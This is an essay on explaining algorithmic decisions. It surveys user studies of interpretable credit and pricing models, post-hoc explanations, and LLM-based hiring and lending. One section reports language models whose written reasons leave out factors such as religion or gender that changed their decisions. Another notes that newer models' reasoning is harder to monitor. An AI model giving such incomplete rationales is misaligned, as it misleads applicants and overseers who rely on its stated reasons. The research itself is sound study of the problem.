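*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models help the people who use them. In the first experiment, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some worked without a model. The others had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. Some of them saw the model's formula, a weighted sum like the scorecard, while the rest saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments, and nearly everyone with a model saw the same predictions.

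For each of 12 apartments, participants who were given a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the predictions best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than even people who saw no formula. A weighted sum of eight features is a very simple model by most standards, so a rule may need to be even shorter for people to follow it.

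Seeing the short formula didn't help people use the model better. On ordinary apartments, their estimates differed from its predictions as much as the estimates of people with the hidden eight-feature model did, and both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

The last two apartments were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't.

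The same pattern appeared when another 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. In a fourth experiment with 800 people, it was a disadvantage again, except for those who also saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula had drawn people's attention away from the apartment. If so, designers can keep showing the formula as long as they also point out unusual cases.

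The researchers themselves found the formula very useful, since they had chosen the odd apartments by reading it and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. A readable model may therefore be more useful to an auditor with time to look for its weak points than to someone who has to judge one case after another.

### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which features of a written rule make it hard to use. They recruited 900 people online and gave them sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. The analysis covers only the 367 people who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over any answer, so the results describe readers who could already handle such rules.

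Adding several newly defined terms to the rules slowed people's answers the most, by about 20 seconds, while making the rules longer slowed them by about 10. Repeating the same condition in several rules made little difference. People were also slower when the rules defined a term once and then used its name than when they spelled out the conditions each time.

None of these changes clearly affected how many answers were right, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. But people made more mistakes, and usually took longer, when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they had to predict a recommendation. A refused applicant who asks whether another 100 euros a month would have changed the decision is asking the harder kind of question.

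The result on new terms suggests a change that lenders could easily try, though rules about alien diets are very different from a letter about a loan. A lender could write "debt payments of 900 euros on an income of 2,400 euros" each time, instead of defining a "debt-service ratio" and referring to it three times.

### Which methods help people predict

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reported the first experiment to isolate the effect of post-hoc explanations on how well people predict a model's outputs. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the networks' outputs, studied explanations and then predicted the same outputs again.

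Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, a series of small edits leading to a different result, a comparison with a typical example (a *prototype*), and a combination of all four. Only two results were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the personal records from about 71% to 82%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points, from about 63%. No method clearly helped with the film reviews. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance, so both results need repeating.

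The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. They rated the combined explanation among the best, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions, and higher ratings weren't associated with more correct answers.

In one case the model judged a review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the result when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary". The anchor covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help them predict the new result. Günther and colleagues' theorems describe the same problem.

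*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the test on personal records with a small learning program instead of students. After 16 examples, the program predicted 94% of outputs correctly with LIME, 89% with anchors and 82% without explanations. The students had scored 82%, 76% and 71% respectively. This suggests that LIME's explanations held more usable information about that model than anchors did, and that people missed some of it.

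### Thinking that one understands

Psychologists have found that people believe they know how bicycles or tides work until they are asked to explain, and call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who had seen SHAP explanations.

The study's participants played private lenders on an invented loan platform. An ensemble of 100 trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. A table of 16 loan requests used colours to show the SHAP value of each feature. A supervisor guided 40 participants through the tasks, and another 107 worked alone online. The participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points and answered eight questions about what the model would predict.

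The online participants rated themselves 4.33 on average before they saw any explanation and 4.75 afterwards. Once they had taken the test and seen their results, the average fell to 3.64. Over the whole session, 72% of them lowered their rating, as did 63% of the supervised group. Out of eight questions, the online participants answered an average of 2.66 correctly and the supervised participants 2.85. Guessing would have produced 1.86, so both groups had learned something about the model, but much less than they thought.

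The online participants became less confident only when they saw how many test answers they had got wrong. In the supervised group, writing down how the model worked was enough to lower the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. The online group spent less time on this task, and their average hardly changed.

The explanations were partly to blame. SHAP values for 16 files don't determine what a model will do with other files, so even someone who read the table perfectly could have gotten some answers wrong. But the participants didn't know this, and the table didn't include a warning about it.

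People can also overrate the model itself. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes experiments with systems that answer questions about pictures. The researchers showed people wrong answers, some of them caused by removing the colour from the pictures. They expected explanations to reveal the problem with colour, but people who saw explanations rated all the systems' abilities higher.

### A credit experiment with 8,860 people

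The experiment closest to the refused applicant's situation comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decisions in five invented cases. Participants knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

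Each participant saw one of four explanations:

- everything the lender knew about the applicant, with the sources and the averages for past applicants, but nothing about how the algorithm used it,
- only the features that the algorithm used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt,
- a combination of the two, limited to the features that the algorithm used,
- the same combination with the exact rule, including its cut-offs.

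The version with the rule is close to a structural explanation. Two of the five decisions were correct. In a third, the algorithm refused an applicant because of a debt collection that didn't appear in their profile. In the last two, the data were right but the logic was poor. The algorithm relied on a single feature to refuse a person who earned £180,000 a year, and it ignored income when it refused another who earned £280,000.

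| Share of participants who | All the data | Combination with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one feature | 77% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 31% |
| Knew which feature mattered most | 67% | 85% |
| Knew how the lender used the algorithm | 46% | 34% |
| Thought they had enough information | 62% | 78% |
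| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 76% |

People who saw the rule were better at naming the most important feature and felt better informed, but they were no better at saying in which direction a feature counted. Fewer of them knew how the lender used the algorithm, and they were much worse at recognising bad logic. The rule itself accounts for part of this, since adding it to the combined explanation reduced the share who challenged the single-feature refusal from 71% to 59%. Over 90% of every group accepted the correct refusal, so the people who saw only the data weren't challenging everything.

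Belton and colleagues suggest that people who had the rule checked whether the lender had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense. Their findings fit the apartment experiments and also show that people could easily spot wrong data with any of the explanations.

However, the result may exaggerate the harm. Both badly reasoned refusals concerned people with very high incomes, so participants could get them right by assuming that rich people repay their debts. The rule might have helped in a case where that assumption was misleading. The researchers also judged whether a decision was wrong using their own prediction of who would miss a payment, which participants couldn't check.

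### Following wrong advice

Many experiments treat the model as an adviser and measure the quality of the person's final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. A person relies on a model appropriately if she can tell correct advice from wrong advice and acts accordingly.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received advice based on several types of data. People who saw only the overall advice responded appropriately 61.8% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, and it reached 66.9% when people also saw separate advice for each type of data. The advice was right in 75% of cases, so always accepting it would have given a higher rate than any of these.

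Across the whole experiment, people rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they were slightly able to tell them apart. But the richer displays didn't make them better at it. The scores rose because people followed the advice more often, which helps when most of the advice is right. With a worse model, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the scores.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) also found over-reliance when it tested three styles of explanation for predictions about business processes. Two of the four predictions were wrong, but participants agreed with more than three on average.

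Explanations improve decisions in some experiments. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier ones. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people spot deceptive texts in the first experiment, but explanations made little difference in the second, where people judged whether texts were positive or negative. This is probably because people can judge the tone of a text for themselves, so the explanations added little to what they already knew.

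It also matters whether readers can check what they are told. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations raised people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources helped them accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. According to another study it cites, explanations prevent people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Applicants can easily check a letter that lists the data about them, but not one that lists only points.

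### Applicants and loan officers

These participants were mostly students and people who take online surveys for money. Hardly any had been the subject of an algorithm's decision or worked with a score professionally. Chromik and colleagues asked theirs to act as lenders, but most said they had no practical knowledge of AI, and none had money at stake in a loan.

A real applicant knows her own finances, so she may recognise a false entry faster than a participant who only imagines being an applicant and has to compare two tables. She also has a reason to read the letter closely. But she wants the loan, so she may challenge a correct refusal. Her letter is also unlikely to begin with a warning that the algorithm makes mistakes.

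A loan officer sees hundreds of cases and knows the business, so she may be better at noticing when a score looks wrong, but she may also be in a hurry. The little evidence on professionals is not encouraging. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of software that supports medical decisions, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short explanations or none avoided over-reliance but reduced trust. Chromik and colleagues cite research in which even data scientists and engineers accepted the charts from explanation tools without question and failed to use them to find faults in the data or the model.

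Under the EU AI Act, the loan officer is expected to understand a score well enough to overrule it. None of these experiments shows that explaining each score would make her better at that. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes methods that help people understand the AI from methods that encourage them to consider the evidence for themselves. A lender could encourage the officer to consider the evidence by having her record her view of the file before she sees the score, which might help more than explaining the score. The third apartment experiment, in which people gave their own estimates first, gives some reason to think this would help, though its participants weren't professionals.

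### Testing a notice on its readers

The Court of Justice requires an explanation under the GDPR to be intelligible, which depends partly on whether readers understand it. A short search found no study that tested real GDPR, AI Act or American credit-denial notices on the people who had received them. The experiment by Belton and colleagues comes closest, but no law required the texts it used.

This gap is surprising in the United States, where lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the notices giving these reasons are meant to discourage discrimination and to show people where their applications fell short, so that they can improve them or correct errors. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports criticism that the notices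 are rarely consumer-friendly or easy to act on. Researchers could check both claims by asking recipients a few questions.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts instead of recipients about explanations for credit decisions under the GDPR. The experts disagreed about whether counterfactuals were easy to understand. One thought that a counterfactual "seems great to make a customer happy" because it shows how to improve, but didn't find it helpful for assessing the risk of discrimination. Expert opinion can't replace a test, because experts may misjudge what other readers find easy. In *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), 103 people answered questions about a bank's system that had refused a loan to a fictional customer called John. When the researchers asked what the system had decided for John, a common wrong answer was the name of the system.

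Lenders in the United Kingdom already have a duty that could produce better evidence. Belton and colleagues note that the regulator's rules require financial firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers make informed decisions. The rules don't specifically mention explaining AI, but a letter about an automated refusal is a communication with a customer.

A test of intelligibility should ask readers to do something with the letter. If it only asked whether they had enough information, the text with the rule would have beaten the plain list of data by 16 points in the British experiment, even though its readers missed far more of the bad decisions. For the applicant with 310 points, a lender could give its letter to a few hundred people and ask them:

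- which facts the lender used, and which of them lowered the score,
- whether the lender would have approved the loan if the missed payment had belonged to somebody else,
- whether anything about the decision seems unreasonable, with some readers receiving a version that contains a deliberate flaw.

The letter that lists her points and the threshold should do well on the first two questions, while the vague letter about "recognised statistical methods" would fail both. The British results suggest that even the better letter may do badly on the third, because readers who see a rule tend to accept it.

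The lender might improve the result by pointing out what the rule leaves out, as the message about odd apartments did. A letter to the person who earned £280,000 could say, "We did not take your income into account." The British experiment did not test a sentence like that, so whether it would work is unknown.

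## What can be explained when a language model makes the decision?

An employer can have a language model screen job applications just by writing instructions for it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) includes the full text of such a *prompt*, the message a user sends to a model. The prompt gives the model the role of a "candidate screening agent" that decides whether the employer should interview a candidate. The job description and the CV follow, with optional statements against bias or in favour of being selective. One version allows only the answers "Yes" and "No", and another has the model write one or two sentences of reasoning first.

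Suppose an employer uses a prompt like this to hire a payroll clerk. The prompt asks for three years of payroll experience, and the model rejects a candidate who has two. The lender's scorecard and its ensemble both used four features, but this employer has no such list. The whole CV goes into the model, including the candidate's name, hobbies and writing style, and nobody decided beforehand which of these should count. If she asks which of her data the model used, the employer can only say that it used the whole CV.

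The model might also answer differently if the employer ran the same CV again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on how language models explain themselves, notes that both the answer and the explanation can change between runs. Users can usually reduce this randomness. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring with anonymised CVs, did so and found that results hardly varied.

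### Three accounts of one rejection

Unlike an ensemble, a language model can write reasons for its own decisions. The employer could ask the model for them before or after it answers, or have researchers examine what happened inside the model.

| Account | What it might contain | Could it have influenced the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | "The job requires three years of payroll experience and the candidate has two." | Yes, because the model produces each word from the words before it |
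| Justification written after the answer | "I rejected the candidate because she has too little experience." | No, because the answer was already there |
| Account of the model's internals | Parts of the model that respond to limited experience made "No" more likely | It describes the computation itself, as far as researchers can read it |

Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a *chain of thought*. This reasoning can influence the answer, so asking for it may change who gets an interview. If an employer asked only for "Yes" or "No" and requested reasons later, it would get a justification for a decision the model might not have made if it had reasoned first.

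*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's *faithfulness*, meaning how well it matches what the model did, from its plausibility and usefulness to readers. All three accounts in the table are plausible, so the candidate can't judge their faithfulness by reading them.

### Reasons that the model leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear among its written reasons. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The method had four steps:

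1. A language model read 30 applications for each task and suggested factors that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone.
2. For each factor, a language model rewrote the applications in two versions that were meant to differ only in that factor.
3. The model under test wrote its reasoning and decided on both versions.
4. Where the two decisions differed, another language model checked whether the reasoning cited the factor.

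Arcuschin and colleagues reported a factor if it shifted a model's decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women in this way, and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black people. The differences were about three to five percentage points. In lending, two models approved more applications written in a formal tone.

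In one of their examples, two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. In the rejection, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while in the approval it found that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It did not mention religion in either case. Over all 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

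The rejected applicant would read a true statement about her debts that looks like a reason. She could discover that this explanation was incomplete only by seeing how the model treated the same debts in another file.

The study's hiring test covered only software engineering jobs, and rewriting a CV can change more than the intended factor. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors, partly for this reason, but some flawed rewrites may have passed. The program that checked the reasoning agreed with human readers in 84 of 100 cases. It also treated a factor as cited when the model mentioned it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed factors this way in loan decisions, calling an applicant's background irrelevant to the financial assessment. The study can't show whether such dismissals were true.

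Written reasoning may still improve the decisions. The earlier hiring study found differences of 6 to 12 points on the same CVs, and Arcuschin and colleagues think the differences they found were smaller partly because their models reasoned first. An employer might therefore have good reason to require written reasoning even if it can't rely on the text as an explanation.

All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may write down less of what they do. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may also be limited in what they can report. A July 2026 paper found that Claude can report on only a small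 part of its internal processing, according to a summary in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's automated relay of Anthropic's research feed.

### Predicting the model from its reasons

An incomplete explanation could still help people predict what the model will do with similar files. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They think older tests, which planted a misleading cue and checked whether the model reported using it, are losing their value because such cues mislead newer models less often.

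Each model answered a question about a person, for example whether an employee with a certain age, salary and job was likely to resign, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a second person, who differed from the first in at most two respects. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. Most of the 7,000 pairs came from real datasets on health, income and business, and the rest were moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues calculated the share of wrong predictions that the explanations removed:

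gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. So the explanations contained information about how the models decide, though most of the errors remained.

Much of this information was not specific to the model. The gains were between 30% and 36%, and they fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible explanation of the answer, whichever model wrote it. The small remainder suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

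Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

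A rejected candidate faces the same risk. If the model wrote that she needed three years of experience, she might spend another year in payroll, apply again, and be rejected for a different reason.

### Whether people benefit too

The predictors in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested people as well. It used StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. A model answered a question, and participants predicted its answer to an altered version, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

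The study used seven kinds of altered question. Three language models each wrote one set, and the researchers made the other four by changing an assumption, replacing a word with a related one, changing a quantity such as "all" to "some", or adding background facts. The 28 participants worked on 50 original questions, each with seven alterations.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
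| Correct predictions by people | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| People's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

People became much more confident but hardly more accurate, and a two-point difference could easily be chance in a study of this size. The explanations helped when they gave a criterion that also applied to the altered question. They sometimes misled people when they included a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly relied on it to predict an answer about police officers.

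Model judges gained far more from the same kinds of explanation than people did. A weaker judge improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. Some of this gain may have come from judges declining to guess when they had no explanation, since the weaker one got only 40.5% of one type of yes-or-no question right, below the 50% expected from guessing. The judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both had answered. A large gain for a model judge is therefore weak evidence that a candidate would benefit.

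The models being explained were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and participants saw only GPT-4's explanations. All three models are now old. Newer ones may give better explanations of their own outputs, but nobody has shown this by repeating the experiment with people.

Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compared the reasons models gave for their answers with attributions to words and sentences in the text. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a model judge predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

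| Explanation given to the judge | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The same attribution, rewritten by a language model to read more smoothly | 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

Reasoning written before the answer did best here, although the January study had found no clear difference between reasoning and justification. Much of its advantage came from what it revealed about the passage. When the judge used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the gain still averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. For a CV, the attribution results suggest highlighting whole sentences instead of single words, since a highlighted "two" means little to a candidate unless she can see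 that it refers to her years in payroll.

### When the judge ignores the explanation

Another weakness of model judges is that they can solve the task themselves and largely ignore the explanation, as seen in the experiments that Poché and colleagues published in September 2026. Telling the judges explicitly to imitate the text-sorting program usually made their predictions worse.

Researchers can try to prevent this by hiding the names of the categories, so that the judge sees "Class 0" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues then supplied an explanation that only linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon". It scored higher than every real explanation in the comparison because it revealed the hidden name.

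The first problem makes explanations look less useful than they might be, and the second makes them look more useful. Swapping in another model's explanations, as Mayne and colleagues did, offers some protection against the second problem because those explanations should reveal much of the same information. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases in which the explained model is wrong, using several judges, and including an empty explanation for comparison.

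### Reading the model's internals

Researchers can also try to explain an answer without relying on anything the model writes. In a method described by Anthropic (2025), researchers first identify the building blocks that a model computes with, such as a pattern of activity that stands for a concept. Anthropic calls these features, although they aren't items of input data. Researchers then work out how the building blocks affect each other on the way to an answer, and draw this as a diagram called a *circuit*. For the payroll candidate, a circuit might run from the words "two years" to a pattern for limited experience, and then to the answer "No". To test it, researchers can suppress the pattern and see whether the answer changes.

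Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed might come from the tools rather than the model. A person needed several hours to understand a circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a job description and a CV can run to a thousand words.

Explaining a language model's decisions was difficult partly because researchers didn't think they could read the model directly. A language model contains many *neurons*, small units that each produce a number, and a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that researchers could trace circuits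 through the original neurons, using no more units than they needed with the second model.

Work from autumn 2026 suggests that most neurons are readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, but warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each fact was usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to it.

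In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model the readable activity covers. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts of one open model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

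These results make circuits more trustworthy, but the circuits are still long. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer for each token, so an application of 1,000 tokens would involve 320,000 activations in a single layer, about 90 times the number of steps in the lender's ensemble. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Even if it is readable, a list of that length is still a computational trace, and somebody has to summarise it before a candidate can use it.

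Researchers can already use a model's internals to answer more general questions about it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a pattern of activity that represents expertise. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed hiring decisions in every model tested. Without that intervention, however, Gemma models were sensitive to a candidate's expertise, while Llama models relied on other attributes. An employer choosing a model would want to know this, but the payroll candidate can't learn from it whether her own expertise or something else led to her rejection.

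Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that developers had deliberately trained into models and hidden. Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain whole models and, Lindsey writes, now concentrates on monitoring models and investigating serious incidents. Such investigations can require specialists and access to the model's weights, and an employer that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have that access. As of December 2026, none of this work has explained a single rejection in a way that an ordinary candidate could use.

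### The prompt as an explanation

If the employer lets the model reject candidates without human involvement, the GDPR entitles the payroll candidate to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The procedure is easy to explain. The employer can send her the prompt, the text of her CV as the model received it, and the model's name and version, and tell her that nobody reviewed the answer.

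The principles behind a language model's decision are harder to explain. On the scorecard, "minus 40 points per missed payment" is the rule that the computer carries out. "Three years of payroll experience" in a prompt is only what the employer asked for. In Creel's terms, the candidate would learn what the employer told the system to do but not the rule it followed. Likewise, a statement against bias proves that the employer told the model not to discriminate, but not that the model complied.

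Even a seemingly unimportant line in the prompt can matter. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a hiring study with five models, had each model read every CV in one of two recruiter roles. One was an experienced recruiter who values fairness but often relies on intuition under time pressure. The study used roles partly because earlier research had found that they can change how a model reasons and bring out biases that don't otherwise appear. Nobody can tell from reading such a line how it affected a particular candidate's assessment.

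The employer could also send the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. This would be a genuine record of the decision, and it might alert her to a mistake, such as a job the model had overlooked. But the evidence does not support presenting this reasoning as the principles actually applied.

The employer can find out more by testing. It could run her application many times, change one fact, and run it again. Suppose it does this and writes to her:

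> A language model read your CV and rejected your application, and no member of staff took part. We had told it to look for three years of payroll experience, and your CV shows two. We have since run your application another 100 times, and the model rejected it 94 times. When we changed the two years to three and left everything else the same, it rejected the application 21 times. Removing your name and hobbies made no clear difference. We do not know how much the rest of your CV counted.

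This letter accurately describes the model's behavior, whatever internal process produced the decision. It also resembles the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice thought could be sufficient for a credit profile, so a court might accept it. But the letter identifies only one fact that mattered. A CV contains hundreds of facts, and the employer tested only the ones it thought of.

Testing a CV is also harder than testing a loan file. The lender can change 900 euros to 700 without changing anything else, but to add a year of experience, the employer has to change dates, which may create an overlap with another job or remove a gap. If the model had rejected the original CV in only 55 of 100 runs, the employer would have to explain that chance played a large part, and it is hard to see what principle it could then claim to have applied.

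The employer could avoid much of this by giving the model a smaller task. The model could use each CV to fill in a short form listing the candidate's years of payroll experience, qualifications and software used, and the employer could apply a published table of points to the form. The candidate could check the form against her own CV, and the table would be the rule that led to the decision. The employer would lose some of the benefit of a language model, since a table can't recognise an unusual career that suits the job.

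## Can a person use an explanation to challenge a decision?

The Court of Justice held that people need an explanation under the GDPR mainly so that they can contest an automated decision. After reading the lender's letter, the applicant with 310 points could reply, "I have lowered my debt payments by 200 euros a month, so please assess me again," or "The missed payment was not mine." Either change would give her the 330 points she needs, but only the second reply disputes the original refusal.

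A new assessment is a form of *recourse*, which means changing one's situation so that the next decision is different. Disputing the missed payment is *contestation*, which means trying to overturn a past decision as wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that people need different information for each. For recourse, the applicant needs to know about facts she can change, such as her debts. To contest the refusal, she may need to know whether her age or sex made a difference, although she can't change either. Recourse also assumes that she and the lender are cooperating, but when she contests the decision, the lender may not want her to find a mistake.

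### Wrong by the lender's own standards

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines whether an algorithmic decision is wrong by the decision maker's own aim. A lender's aim is to lend to people who will repay. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%.

| Decision | What it depends on | Example |
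|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether she would in fact repay | Approve, because she would |
| Epistemically correct | The true chance of repayment for people with her features | Approve, because 93% of them repay |
| Actual | The model's estimate from the data on file | Refuse, because the model estimates 86% |

The lender can't know the normatively correct decision in advance. Even a perfect model would refuse some people who would have repaid, because people with the same features behave differently, and the lender accepts some of these errors when it chooses a threshold. The epistemically correct decision is the best one the lender can make with the features it uses. The applicant in the table has a good complaint because the model's estimate was wrong for her features, even though nobody can prove that she would repay.

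This definition leaves out objections to the standard itself. The consumer in Hesse might think it unfair to count her time at an address, even if that predicts defaults well. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on ethical grounds, but they concentrate on factual errors because an organisation that takes its own aims seriously should want to correct them. That motive matters because most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant usually has to persuade the lender.

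### Looking for an unreasonable rule

Many lawyers and computer scientists expect explanations to help by exposing rules that people find unreasonable. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how this works. Doctors who learned that the pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma knew at once that something was wrong. In another well-known case, researchers used LIME on a model that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that it relied on snow in the background, which anyone can see is not a feature of either animal.

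Selbst and Barocas value this kind of intuition because people know a great deal that isn't in the training data. But these examples are easy because the rules are obviously wrong. If the pneumonia model had relied on a history of skin cancer, even a specialist might not know whether the link was a fluke or a discovery. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. People can easily invent a reason for this, but it may be false. Selbst and Barocas could have explained the husky example convincingly with either animal in the snow, and while writing about it they disagreed about which it was until they looked it up.

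Like Kroll, they conclude that people who want to judge a rule also need records of how its developers arrived at it. A lender that wants to maximise profit may build a different model from one that wants to minimise defaults, and the finished rule may not show which aim the lender had.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even a sound intuition combined with an accurate explanation usually doesn't show that a decision was wrong. They trained a decision tree on the German credit dataset and found the refused applicant who was closest to approval. This person had asked for a loan of 1,344 and would have been approved for 1,382. That conflicts with two sensible rules: nearly identical people should get the same decision, and asking for more money shouldn't help. The tree evidently made a mistake, but perhaps it should have refused both loans.

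The proof uses a simple example. Let x describe an applicant's finances on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the true chance of repayment is x. The lender wants to approve people whose chance is above 50%. Its model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so the lender approves everyone with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. The lender tells her that it would have approved her at 0.26. She objects, rightly, that such similar people deserve the same decision. But the correct decision for both is a refusal, so the model's mistake was to approve the person at 0.26. Freiesleben and colleagues call her decision *somewhere contestable*, meaning that the model makes a wrong decision about at least one file within a small distance of hers.

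LIME can reveal even less. For a person at 0.60, it would report that better finances lower the estimate. This is absurd, and the model's 80% estimate is wrong. But the model correctly approves this person and everyone nearby, so the absurd explanation reveals only a wrong probability.

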